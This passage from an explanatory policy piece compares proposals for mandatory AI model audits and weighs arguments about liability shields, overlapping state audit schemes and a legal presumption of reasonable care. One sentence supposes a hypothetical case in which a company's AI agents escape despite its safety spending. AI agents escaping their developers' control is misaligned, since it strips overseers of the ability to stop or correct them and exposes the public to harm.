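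| Compulsory vetting | Third Way | CAISI or licensed verifiers judge each model | No release for a model that fails |
| Advanced AI framework | Anthropic | Independent evaluators test models and review risk reports | Government can block or reverse a release |
| AB 1 | Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, Rob Bonta, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project | Evaluators assigned by the state | Emergency state orders, alongside the attorney general's civil suits |

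Industry critics complain that such combinations make companies pay for oversight more than once. TechNet also warned that California, Ohio and Connecticut were developing different audit schemes, which might impose incompatible demands. A single federal standard would resolve that second concern, provided it was working before Congress overrode the state laws.

Supporters of a liability shield argue that companies will avoid audits that can only hurt them in court. In 2025, a coalition of Californian consumer and children's groups replied that regulation should be compulsory, so that nobody needs a reward for accepting it. An honest audit can also help a careful developer in court. If the company in the example had spent the $20 million and its agents had escaped anyway, the report and receipts would have been its best defence against a negligence claim.

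The critics have a stronger argument when they say that a company could follow every recommendation and still lose in court. Legislators could respond by having courts presume that the company took reasonable care, but only for the risks the evaluator examined. The presumption would lapse if the company hid information, ignored a warning or substantially changed the model. This would protect a developer that cooperated, but preventing a catastrophe would still require somebody with the power to stop the model in time.
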